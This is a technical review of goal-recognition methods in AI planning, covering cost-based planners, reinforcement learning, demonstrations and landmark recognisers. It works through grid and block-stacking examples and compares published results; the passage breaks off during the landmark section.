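# Recognising goals from partial behaviour: planners, reinforcement learning and demonstrations compared

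## The recognition problem and three sources of expected behaviour

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing from an incomplete record of its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the system that infers its goal is called the recogniser. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen robot that fetches the right utensils for a cook without interrupting to ask. Other uses include tutoring software, surveillance and help for disabled people.

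Goal recognition grew out of plan recognition, which seeks the agent's whole course of action and not only its goal. Many papers still use the two names interchangeably. Older systems mostly matched what they observed against a plan library, a handwritten collection of ways to reach each goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a description of the available actions and their effects, and used planning software to work out how an agent would reach each goal. They described the task as "planning in reverse", since a recogniser starts from actions and looks for the goal.

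Every goal recogniser needs some expectation of how an agent heading for each goal would behave. Without one, a step to the east gives no evidence about which goal the agent is pursuing. The expectation can come from a planner, from trial-and-error learning in a simulator, or from recordings of agents with known goals. Many of the differences between recognisers result from this choice.

### The formal problem

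Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define a recognition task as a tuple of four parts, written here as (D, s₀, 𝒢, O). D describes the environment (its possible states, the available actions and their effects), s₀ is the initial state, 𝒢 is a finite set of candidate goals, and O is the sequence of observations. A planning task is nearly the same, but it has only one goal and no observations. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses this formulation. Nearly all work assumes that the true goal is in 𝒢, and most recognisers will select a candidate even when it isn't.

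*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. We can place this example on a grid without obstacles, where each move goes one cell north, south, east or west and costs 1. Home is at (0,0), the grocery at (3,3) and the workplace at (3,−3), so both destinations are six moves from home. The person moves east twice, then north once.

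After two moves the walker is at (2,0), four moves from either destination and still on a shortest path to both. It is unclear whether these moves are evidence for either destination. The third move takes the walker to (2,1), three moves from the grocery and five from the workplace. This favours the grocery, but it is harder to say by how much, and whether the answer changes for a walker with habits.

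A recogniser's answer can take several forms. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method was a filter: it kept every goal for which some cheapest plan fitted the observations, and dropped the rest. A filter may leave nothing when the record is messy and everything when the record is short, so a ranking or a probability distribution is usually more useful. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, obtained the distribution from Bayes' rule:

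P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) P(G)

The prior P(G) is the probability of goal G before any observation. The likelihood P(O | G) is the probability of the record O if the agent is pursuing G. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the results sum to 1, gives the posterior P(G | O).

Suppose the walker goes to work on four days out of five, so that the priors are 0.8 for the workplace and 0.2 for the grocery. If the record is equally likely under both goals, the posteriors equal the priors. If the record is three times as likely for a shopper as for a commuter, the posterior for the grocery rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43, and the workplace is still more likely. Meneguzzi and Pereira found that in practice virtually every probabilistic recogniser sets the priors equal, so the posteriors depend only on the likelihoods.

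And the likelihood is the hard part. Ramírez and Geffner write it as a sum over complete action sequences τ:

P(O | G) = Σ P(O | τ) P(τ | G)

With accurate observations, P(O | τ) is 1 if τ contains the observed actions in the right order and 0 otherwise. That leaves P(τ | G), the probability that an agent with goal G would follow τ, which Bayes' rule does not provide. Planners, reinforcement learning and demonstrations are three ways to obtain this probability or a score to use in its place.

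### Planners, policies and demonstrations

A planner is a program that takes a domain model, an initial state and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from that state. The model is often written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, where each action has preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and effects (what changes). On the grid, moving east from (0,0) requires the walker to be at (0,0) and leaves the walker at (1,0). An optimal planner guarantees a lowest-cost plan, while a satisficing planner returns any workable plan and usually finishes much sooner. Ramírez and Geffner derive the likelihood from the difference in cost between the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that does not. Other planner-based recognisers don't use probabilities and instead score a goal by the share of its unavoidable steps that the agent has already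 taken. Both approaches normally require someone to write the domain model first.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written model with experience. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each transition. On the grid, the states are cells, each move has only one possible outcome, and the reward might be 100 for reaching the grocery and 0 for anything else. The learner tries actions and uses the rewards to improve either a policy π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state, or a Q-function Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. To recognise goals, one trains a separate policy or Q-function for each candidate goal.

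When the record is an unbroken stretch from the start, a policy gives the likelihood almost for free:

P(O | G) ∝ π_G(a₀ | s₀) × π_G(a₁ | s₁) × …

The transition probabilities belong in the product too, but they are the same for every goal and cancel out. Many recognisers instead use a simpler score, such as the sum of the Q-values along the observed path. Such a score can rank goals, but it is not a probability, so a goal that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as likely.

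The third source is demonstrations: recorded trajectories of agents pursuing known goals. Here the expectation describes what agents actually do, which need not be the cheapest thing to do. The person in Elhadad and colleagues' example likes to walk to the grocery through a park that lies to the north. Going north first takes no longer than going east first, so a recogniser that looks only at route length has no reason to tell the two apart. Past walks reveal that this person rarely sets off east for groceries. Transfer the habit to the grid, and the two moves east are no longer neutral: they point to the workplace. (What the move north should then count for is much less obvious.)

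The park walker's behaviour is systematically biased because they consistently prefer one of several equally efficient routes to the goal. Behaviour is suboptimal when it is less efficient than the best route, as when a walker zigzags. The park walker's behaviour is not suboptimal, because no other route is more efficient than theirs.

Two established methods learn from demonstrations. Imitation learning produces a policy that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward or cost function that would explain the behaviour, and often a policy along with it. Goal recognition also starts from someone else's actions, but it is a problem whose answer is a goal, while these are learning methods that output a policy or a reward function. Running either method on the walker's past trips does not reveal where the walker is going today. However, if either method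 is used to train one policy per destination, each policy can score today's walk.

Researchers disagree on whether the reward function is worth recovering. Amado and colleagues consider this step redundant because recognition requires only a model of what the agent would do, not why. The argument for recovering the reward function is that, unlike a copied policy, it can be used to plan again when the map or the destinations change.

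*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the field by whether the recogniser starts with an explicit model of the environment. Model-based recognisers do, and a human expert usually supplies it. The survey separates model-free recognisers into model-agnostic ones, which never build a model, and model-approximate ones, which first learn or complete a rough model and then reason with it. It also sorts them by type of environment, technique, input data, form of observation and form of answer. Eight of the 22 papers it classifies are model-agnostic. Six of those train classifiers on labelled examples and only two use reinforcement learning.

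The survey's classification separates some methods that use recorded behaviour. A neural network that maps action traces directly to goals is model-agnostic, while a process model built from the same traces is model-approximate. In both, the expected behaviour comes from recordings, so they belong together in a comparison by source.

### Gaps, noise and agents that know

*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identifies 20 assumptions that model-based recognisers make, often implicitly. Several concern terms that seem clear but are ambiguous, such as "partial observability". In most of AI, this means that each observation shows only part of the state, as in poker, where the other players' hands are hidden, but in goal recognition it more often means that some of the agent's steps are missing from the record.

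Even in that second sense, "partial" can mean either that the recogniser sees only the start of a trajectory or that steps may be missing anywhere. Elhadad and colleagues show their recogniser, for example, the first 20 to 40% of a trajectory. Amado and colleagues delete steps at random. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the record as an ordered subsequence of the plan, with possible gaps at any position. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a is compatible with observing b, d, a but not b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan.

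Papers would report the opening half of a route and a random half of it both as 50% observability, but the two can give the recogniser different evidence. Suppose the walker's full route is east, east, north, east, north, north. The opening half is always east, east, north. A random half might be north, north, north, which makes the grocery almost certain to be the goal, or east, east, east, which favours neither goal on route length alone. With random gaps, the recogniser also cannot tell how many steps are missing between two observations. Opening stretches are the natural test for a system that has to help early, and random gaps for one with unreliable sensors.

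A noisy observation differs from a missing one in that it is false, as when the sensor registers "south" although the walker went north. Masters and Vered recommend reserving the word "noise" for such errors, because many authors also apply it to detours that the agent really made. Amado and colleagues, for instance, create their noisy trajectories by inserting two valid but wasteful actions, after which the agent has to backtrack. Masters and Vered would call this suboptimal behaviour, and a recogniser that handles it may not handle a faulty sensor.

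Recognition problems also differ in the agent's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the default, the agent is unaware of the recogniser or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates and tries to make its goal plain; a cooperative shopper on the grid would go north at once. In deceptive or obstructed recognition, the agent hides its goal; a deceptive shopper might start out south. Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that many leading recognisers can be misled because they make the keyhole assumption.

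Masters and Vered also list the default assumptions that the agent has a single, unchanging goal and that it shares the recogniser's model of the world, including its costs. This last assumption is strong, because an agent that is optimal by its own costs can look irrational by the recogniser's.

### Precision, recall and two kinds of accuracy

Researchers test a recogniser on records whose true goal they know, commonly sampled from plans that a planner produced. The recogniser returns the goal it ranks highest, or several if they tie. Its spread is the average number of goals it returns per record. Recall is the share of true goals that it returns, and precision is the share of returned goals that are true. The F1-score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

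Spread, the average number of goals a recogniser returns, matters because a recogniser can raise its recall by returning more tied goals. Gusmão and colleagues compared language models with a recogniser that counts unavoidable steps. With 10% of the actions visible, the model GPT-OSS had the true goal among its answers in 67.3% of problems, against 44.8% for the step counter. But GPT-OSS returned 4.9 goals on average, against 1.3 for the step counter, and its precision was lower, at 27.6% against 39.4%.

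The literature uses "accuracy" for two different quantities. Ramírez and Geffner, and later Gusmão and colleagues, count a problem as correct when the true goal is among the top-ranked candidates. With one true goal per problem, this is recall. Amado and colleagues use the standard machine-learning definition, which treats each candidate as a separate decision and measures the share of candidates that the recogniser correctly accepts or rejects.

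With ten candidates, one of them true, the two come apart badly:

| What the recogniser returns | Spread | True goal among top-ranked | Correct accept/reject decisions | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal only | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The true goal and one other | 2 | 100% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One goal picked at random | 1 | 10% | 82% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always one wrong goal | 1 | 0% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
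| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 90% | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
| All ten goals | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With ten candidate goals, a recogniser that always picks a single wrong goal scores 80% on the second measure, because it correctly rejects eight of the nine false goals. A recogniser that returns nothing scores as well as one that always narrows the ten candidates to two, including the right one. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests, the small language model Qwen 3.5 often returned nothing.

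The gap also appears in published results, but in the other direction. When Amado and colleagues ran Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser on block-stacking problems with four candidates and 10% of the steps visible, its recall was 0.90, but its accuracy by the second definition was 0.44. It nearly always returned the true goal, but with so many other goals tied with it that precision was only 0.25.

The second measure also rises with the number of candidates n. A recogniser that always names one wrong goal scores 1 − 2/n, which is 0% with two candidates, 50% with four and 90% with twenty. An accuracy of 90% may therefore be excellent in an experiment with few candidates but worthless in one with twenty.

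## Comparing plan costs: Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser

Ramírez and Geffner assume that agents avoid plans that cost more than necessary. If someone's recorded steps fit a shortest route to the grocery but would be a detour on the way to work, the grocery is the better explanation. A planner can calculate how much the detour adds to the plan's cost, and the recogniser uses this to estimate the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

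### Goals that need no detour

The 2009 filter applies this assumption strictly, keeping a goal only if one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in order. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent rearranging a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and then pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions. Only "tray" has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions, so the recogniser drops the other two words.

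Ordinary planners don't accept observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner write them into the planning problem. They give each observed action a duplicate that has the same effects and also switches on a marker, a fact recording that the observation is done. A duplicate can be used only if the previous observation's marker is already on. With all the markers added to the goal, any plan that achieves it must include every observed action in order. The recogniser compares the optimal cost of achieving the goal with and without the markers, and keeps the goal if the two costs are equal.

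Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on 2,447 problems from four domains: spelling words with blocks, navigating a network of locations, fetching keys on a grid and delivering packages. With 10% of the actions visible, the filter cut about 20 candidate words to 10 on average, and with 30% visible it cut them to 3.7. The filter always kept the true goal, but only because every record came from an optimal plan. The method was slow, averaging from about two minutes per problem for key-fetching to 39 minutes for navigation. A rough cost estimate without search took under a second, and its goal sets overlapped with the exact ones by 74 to 100%.

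### From a filter to a probability

The 2009 method can fail if the agent takes a single unnecessary step. In their 2010 paper, Ramírez and Geffner show an agent crossing an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals by a slightly winding path. No optimal plan for any of the goals fits this path, so the 2009 method would discard all six, including the true one.

The 2010 method measures the size of the detour instead of rejecting every detour. For each goal G and record O it computes a cost difference:

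Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Here c(G, O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for G that contains all the observed steps in order, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. A plan counts as "not O" if it misses at least one observed step or takes them in a different order, even if it shares most of them. The recogniser subtracts one cost from the other because a distant goal has a high cost whatever the agent has done so far, so comparing c(G, O) alone would favour nearby goals.

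The compilation is simpler too. The observed actions themselves now switch on the markers, each one only if the previous marker is on, so the last marker is on exactly when the plan has completed the record. The planner then runs twice for each goal G, once to reach G with the last marker on and once to reach G with it off.

To turn costs into probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume that plans become exponentially less likely as they become more expensive:

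P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β c(G, O)) and P(not O | G) ∝ exp(−β c(G, not O))

These two probabilities must sum to 1, which gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ))

The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. The likelihood is one half when Δ is 0 and falls towards 0 as Δ grows.

For the walker who starts at (0,0), with the grocery at (3,3) and the workplace at (3,−3), the calculation with β = 1 and equal priors is as follows:

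| Record | Goal | Cheapest plan with record | Cheapest plan without | Δ | P(O given G) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east | Grocery | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| East, east | Workplace | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| East, east, north | Grocery | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| East, east, north | Workplace | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

After two moves east the goals tie. A commuter who then went north would need eight moves in total instead of six.

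The figure of 0.81 depends heavily on β. After the same three moves, the grocery's probability is only 0.53 with β = 0.1, but 0.995 with β = 3. With equal priors, the goal with the smallest Δ ranks first whatever the value of β, but a system that acts only above some level of confidence needs a sensible β. The posterior also depends on the priors. If the walker goes to work on four days out of five, the posterior for the grocery after the move north is about 0.51, because the evidence of one detour roughly offsets the habit of going to work.

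### What the formula approximates

Ramírez and Geffner replace the likelihood's sum over all possible plans with its largest term, so the number of equally good plans has no effect. There are twenty shortest routes from home to the grocery, and three of them begin east, east, north. A shopper who chose among the shortest routes at random would start this way 15% of the time, but the formula gives a probability of 50%.

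The approximation can change the answer when goals differ in how many short routes they have. Suppose there is also a bakery at (3,0), directly east of home. Its only shortest route begins with the two observed moves east. Avoiding either move takes two extra moves, so Δ is 3 − 5 = −2 and the likelihood is 0.88. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.47 for the bakery and 0.27 for each of the other two destinations. Favouring the bakery seems right, since only some of the shortest routes to the other destinations begin with the observed moves. But if walkers chose at random among shortest routes, the bakery's posterior would be 0.71.

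The formula also can't account for a habit that adds no cost to the plan. For the park walker, two moves east should suggest the workplace, but they still produce an exact tie. A modeller could in principle lower the cost of walking through the park in the domain model, but would first have to know about the preference. Changing β doesn't help, because it only controls how the recogniser treats extra cost. Other recognisers model an agent's planning mistakes, which are a different way to depart from the cheapest plan.

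### The original experiments

Ramírez and Geffner tested the probabilistic version in six domains. Three resembled those of the 2009 paper: block words, a key-fetching grid and package logistics. The others concerned a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus and a cook preparing a meal. They sampled 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the actions in a hidden plan, with 15 problems for each combination of domain and percentage. The hidden plans were suboptimal in the campus and kitchen domains and optimal in the other four.

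The table compares an optimal planner with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. Each time is the average for a complete recognition problem, which takes two planner calls per candidate goal.

| Domain (average candidates) | Actions visible | Optimal: time | Optimal: true goal among top-ranked | Optimal: spread | Greedy: time | Greedy: true goal among top-ranked | Greedy: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
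| Block words (20) | 10% | 1,184 s | 100% | 6.0 | 53 s | 0% | 1.7 |
| Block words (20) | 50% | 1,423 s | 100% | 2.2 | 53 s | 54% | 1.2 |
| Key grid (7.5) | 10% | 73 s | 75% | 1.4 | 4 s | 75% | 1.4 |
| Key grid (7.5) | 50% | 203 s | 100% | 1.0 | 9 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Hacking (15) | 10% | 26 s | 100% | 1.8 | 4 s | 100% | 2.2 |
| Hacking (15) | 50% | 104 s | 100% | 1.0 | 4 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Logistics (10) | 10% | 121 s | 90% | 2.3 | 4 s | 60% | 1.8 |
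| Logistics (10) | 50% | 813 s | 100% | 1.2 | 5 s | 100% | 1.2 |
| Campus (2) | 10% | 0.7 s | 93% | 1.3 | 0.7 s | 67% | 1.3 |
| Campus (2) | 50% | 1.1 s | 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 s | 80% | 1.1 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10% | 78 s | 88% | 1.3 | 1.6 s | 88% | 1.3 |
| Kitchen (3) | 50% | 219 s | 100% | 1.3 | 0.7 s | 100% | 1.3 |

With half or more of the actions visible, the optimal planner placed the true goal among the top-ranked candidates in every problem. With 10% visible, it sometimes failed to do so, even though its costs were exact. Ramírez and Geffner regard such failures as reasonable because a false goal predicts the observed actions better than the true goal if all of its optimal plans contain those actions and only some of the true goal's do.

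The greedy planner fails for a different reason, which is that it can return needlessly long plans. Δ is the difference between two plan costs and is often only a step or two, so the extra steps can easily give it the wrong sign. In block words with 10% visible, the greedy planner never ranked the true goal at the top. A third planner, which kept improving its plans until a 240-second limit, matched the optimal planner's accuracy everywhere except in that condition, where it reached 75%.

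The recogniser achieved these results under favourable conditions. It had the complete initial state and the same domain model that generated the behaviour, including the right costs. Every action also had only one possible outcome. Given the model, the method needs no training or recordings, and a new candidate goal only has to be added to the list. But the method has to plan for every candidate during recognition.

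### Ranking goals from the current position

When the observer follows an agent live, each new observation changes both planning problems for each goal, so the number of planner calls rises to 2 × goals × observations. Ten goals and thirty observations would take 600 calls.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, reduce this work for navigation, where a state is a location. They replace c(G, not O) with c(G), the cost of the cheapest route from the start to the goal, whether or not it fits the record. This cost doesn't change as observations arrive, so a planner can compute it once. They prove that Δ stays the same unless every cheapest route to the goal contains the record, and they report that the simpler formula takes less than half the time. Only the bakery meets that condition here, so its Δ becomes 0 instead of −2, and all three destinations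 are tied after two moves east.

They then remove the record from the calculation. A route that fits the record consists of the path so far and the cheapest continuation from the current position. The path so far costs the same whatever the goal, so it cannot affect the ranking. What remains is

c(current position, G) − c(start, G)

For the walker at (2,1), this is 3 − 6 = −3 for the grocery and 5 − 6 = −1 for the workplace. The grocery's value is still lower by 2, so the ranking is the same, but the posteriors change. Putting −3 and −1 into the likelihood formula with β = 1 gives posteriors of 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 0.81 and 0.19.

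Masters and Sardina describe an airport where security staff want to know which gate a passenger is heading for. The entrances and gates are known in advance, so a computer can calculate the probability of each gate from every location beforehand and look it up when the passenger appears. The staff don't need to track the passenger through the shops and bathrooms. They can also calculate a radius around a gate within which that gate is always the most probable destination.

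This result also means that cost-based recognition in navigation ignores the route an agent took to its current position. Going east, east, north and going north, east, east both lead to (2,1), so they produce the same ranking. If someone always starts grocery trips through the park, however, the two walks should be quite different evidence about their goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, also propose a formula that adjusts the recogniser's confidence when the agent behaves suboptimally, but it does not account for the park habit.

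### Replanning only when the evidence changes

In continuous space, the cost of a plan that avoids the record is of little use, because a path can miss an observed point by a hair's breadth and cost practically the same as one that goes through it. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, therefore build on an approach called goal mirroring, in which the observer plans as if it were in the agent's place. It scores each goal by a ratio:

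score(G) = cost of the ideal plan / cost of the best plan through the observations

The plan through the observations joins the path so far to a newly planned continuation. On the grid, the grocery scores 6/6 = 1 and the workplace scores 6/8 = 0.75. Dividing each score by their sum gives 0.57 for the grocery and 0.43 for the workplace.

Basic mirroring computes one ideal plan per goal, then a new continuation for every goal after every observation, so it makes goals × (observations + 1) planner calls. Vered and Kaminka add two rules to reduce this number. The recogniser replans only if the new observation lies closer to another goal's predicted path than to the leading goal's. It also permanently discards a goal when the agent turns away from the predicted path to that goal by more than a set angle (120° in their experiments).

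They tested the rules on 220 problems in a simulated three-dimensional building, with 20 to 76 observations per problem:

| Version | Planning time | Planner calls | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mirroring | 105.0 s | 265 | 20.2% |
| Replan only when needed | 50.0 s | 149 | 33.9% |
| Discard goals | 74.9 s | 151 | 40.5% |
| Both rules | 36.5 s | 91 | 40.2% |
| Never replan | 7.1 s | 9 | 9.5% |

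Together, the two rules cut time and calls by about two-thirds and doubled the share of rankings that put the true goal first. Vered and Kaminka attribute part of the improvement to removing unlikely goals, whose inaccurate plans would disturb the ranking. The gain shrank when they added nine more goals close to existing ones, with the true goal ranked first 25.8% of the time with both rules and 19.5% without them. Discarding goals is also risky because a recogniser that eliminates the true goal can never recover it.

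Even basic mirroring helped a simulated robot football player that had to take up a position matching its teammate's destination. From all three starting points and for all four destinations, the robot using mirroring arrived sooner than one that waited for the teammate to finish moving, but later than one that knew the destination in advance.

### Planning beforehand and matching paths

A recogniser can also do its planning before the agent moves. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) describes a recogniser that stores approximate trajectories to each goal and compares observations with them by straight-line distance, so it calls no planner during recognition. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stored trajectories but replaces straight-line distance with a richer comparison.

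A path signature is a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the shape of a path of any length. The first level contains the total movement in each dimension. The second adds terms that depend on the order of the movements, such as the sum of each northward step multiplied by the distance already travelled east. Two walks that end in the same place can therefore have different signatures. For the walk east, east, north, this term is 2 × 1 = 2. For north, east, east, it is 0, because the walker goes north before going east.

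Before recognition, the system samples several good trajectories to each goal and arranges the signatures of their opening stretches in a tree. It merges nearly identical branches and removes steps that add little. During recognition, it computes the signature of the observed path and measures that signature's distance d from the corresponding point on each branch. It scores each branch as 1 − exp(−1/d²) and gives each goal the score of its highest-scoring branch.

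This comparison assumes that the observed agent and the stored trajectory advance at the same pace. Optional dynamic time warping removes this assumption by stretching or compressing one sequence in time until it best fits the other. It also helps when observations are missing and the system has filled the gaps by interpolation.

Tesch and colleagues tuned the system on 10 maps from the game StarCraft and tested it on 18 others, with seven candidate goals per problem:

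| Recogniser | Precision | Planner calls | Time before recognition | Time during recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mirroring | 38.7% | 49 | 2,900 s | 12,000 s |
| Mirroring with both rules | 42.1% | 30 | 2,800 s | 5,900 s |
| Stored paths, straight-line distance | 47.9% | 7 | 170 s | 0.039 s |
| Path signatures | 50.7% | 7 | 330 s | 0.030 s |
| Path signatures with time warping | 53.6% | 7 | 280 s | 20.5 s |

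Recognition time fell from over three hours to a few hundredths of a second. Most of that gain comes from storing paths in advance, which the straight-line method already did. Adding signatures and time warping raises that method's precision by 5.7 points, but its results varied between maps with a standard deviation of 9 points. Time warping also makes recognition much slower. Every recogniser in the table returned one goal per problem and was right about half the time or less, so the reported accuracies of 84.6 to 86.7% must also count correctly rejected goals.

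Storing paths still requires planning, but the planning is done earlier. The stored trajectories run from a particular start to particular goals, so changing either requires new ones. They are also sampled, so a signature can reveal the park walker's habit only if the stored paths reflect it. Tesch and colleagues suggest using past trajectories instead of sampled ones, which would bring the method close to learning from demonstrations.

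Path signatures have a smaller advantage in discrete planning domains, where a state is a list of true and false facts with no natural geometry. In these domains, path signatures reached 52.0% precision, compared with 47.3% for mirroring and 44.8% for a landmark recogniser, which counts necessary steps without calling a planner. These differences were small relative to the variation between domains. Path signatures also took longer during recognition, at 10.1 seconds compared with about 0.6 for the landmark recogniser.

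### False observations and several good plans

Missing observations are not a particular problem for Ramírez and Geffner's method, because a plan only has to contain the observed actions in order. False observations are more serious. If a sensor wrongly registers a move, the compilation forces every plan for c(G, O) to include it. The false move may add a detour on the way to the true goal, or make the planning problem impossible to solve.

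According to Masters and Sardina, Sohrabi and colleagues (2016) extended the method with weights for noisy and missing observations, so that a plan can leave an observation unexplained but incurs a penalty for doing so. They also treated observations as facts about the world, because an observer often sees the result of an action but not the action. They used a top-k planner, which returns several high-quality plans instead of one, and combined the results. Masters and Sardina credit this combination with producing more reliable answers with less computation.

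Using several plans also addresses the weakness of the single-plan approximation. If a recogniser has all twenty shortest routes to the grocery, it can calculate that only three begin east, east, north. The choice of k, the number of plans, matters because a planner that returned only five of the twenty might leave out all three.

### Goals made of smaller tasks

The methods so far treat a plan as a flat sequence of actions. A hierarchical task network instead describes how larger tasks break down into smaller ones. For example, making soup might consist of fetching an onion, chopping it and cooking. Höller and colleagues (2018) extended Ramírez and Geffner's compilation to such networks, but their recogniser returns a single goal with no probabilities.

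Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, add the probabilities. In their model, the agent chooses how to break its goal into actions and then what order to do them in, and the observer sees some or all of the actions carried out so far. For each goal, the recogniser divides the probability of the best explanation that fits the observed actions by the probability of the best explanation overall. This ratio is the hierarchical counterpart of the cost difference, since a goal becomes less probable when its best explanation doesn't fit the observed actions.

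Their kitchen domain has more than 1,000 possible meals, far too many for two planner calls each. The recogniser therefore collects at most five goals whose plans fit the record, and calculates probabilities only for those. With every action in the opening stretch visible, it performed as follows:

| Share of plan seen | Höller and colleagues: correct | Zhang and colleagues: top answer correct | Zhang and colleagues: true goal in top three |
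|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

The fairest comparison is between single answers, where the new method is more accurate early and less accurate later. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test records came from planners that minimise cost, which favours a recogniser that assumes cost is minimised. When they replaced their three-stage model with a formula based on plan cost alone, the top answer was correct 91.3% of the time at the 80% stage. Removing a fifth of the observed actions eliminated most of the early advantage. At the 40% stage, the three-stage model and the older recogniser were then both correct about 22% of the time. The probabilistic versions took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 seconds for the older recogniser.

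In Monroe, a standard plan-recognition benchmark, the new method ranked the true goal among its top three in 65% of problems when given a tenth of the plan, compared with 30% for the older recogniser. Both reached 100% when given 30% of the plan. Zhang and colleagues left out problems on which the older recogniser needed more than 500 seconds.

The framework can also, in theory, tolerate actions unrelated to the goal. When Zhang and colleagues inserted an irrelevant "add milk" into a record of someone cooking spaghetti carbonara, the older recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they inserted an irrelevant "add spaghetti", it returned no answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method would keep the true goal as a candidate, given a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a hierarchical plan. They had no such planner, so they could not test this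 part of the method.

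## Counting necessary steps: the landmark recogniser

Ramírez and Geffner's method and its successors compare plan costs, so they have to run a planner for every candidate goal, before or during recognition. A landmark recogniser instead lists the steps that every plan for each goal must include, and favours the goal for which the agent has completed the largest share of these steps.

A landmark for a goal is a fact that becomes true at some point in every plan for that goal, or an action that every such plan includes. To put block A on block B, for example, a robot hand must at some point hold A while B has nothing on top of it. Because those two facts must be true together, they form a conjunctive landmark. In a disjunctive landmark, at least one of several facts must become true, as when a truck must pass through any one of three neighbouring towns to reach a depot.

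### Finding landmarks in a simplified problem

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi introduced two ways of scoring goals by their landmarks in *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition* (2017), and developed and tested them more fully in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019). Because finding every landmark is as hard as planning, they extract only a subset, using an algorithm by Hoffmann and colleagues (2004).

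The algorithm works on a simplified problem in which actions add facts but never remove any. For example, after a hand picks up a block, the hand still counts as empty and the block still counts as being on the table. Since facts are never removed, a program can test whether a goal is reachable by adding facts layer by layer until the goal appears or there are no new facts to add. The test takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

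The algorithm works backwards from the goal. If all the actions that could produce a needed fact share a precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark. To check it, the algorithm deletes every action that produces it and tests whether the goal is still reachable in the simplified problem. If it isn't, the precondition is a true landmark, because a goal that can't be reached in the simplified problem can't be reached in the real one either. The algorithm misses steps that are necessary only because actions undo earlier work.

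### Two scores and a worked example

The recogniser next marks which landmarks the agent has achieved. It counts those that were true at the start and those that appear in the preconditions or effects of an observed action. It also counts any landmark that must come before one already counted, which helps fill gaps in the record. If every route to D passes through A, B and C in that order, seeing the agent arrive at C is enough to count A and B as well.

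The goal-completion score treats a goal as a set of sub-goals, the separate facts that make it up. For each sub-goal it takes the share of landmarks achieved, then averages the shares:

completion(G) = (1 / number of sub-goals) × Σ (landmarks achieved for g / all landmarks for g)

The sum runs over the sub-goals g of G. The uniqueness score gives each landmark a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of candidate goals it belongs to, so landmarks that few candidates share count for more. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks.

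Pereira and colleagues illustrate both scores with three towers of blocks that spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. At the start D is on B, E is on A, and R and S stand alone on the table. The observer sees the agent lift E off A and put E on D.

| Goal | Landmarks achieved | Goal completion | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BED | 5 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SAD | 5 of 11 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

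RED has four sub-goals. The agent has achieved the only landmark for "R is clear", all three for "E is on D", and one of three for each of "R is on E" and "D is on the table". The average of 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3 is 0.67.

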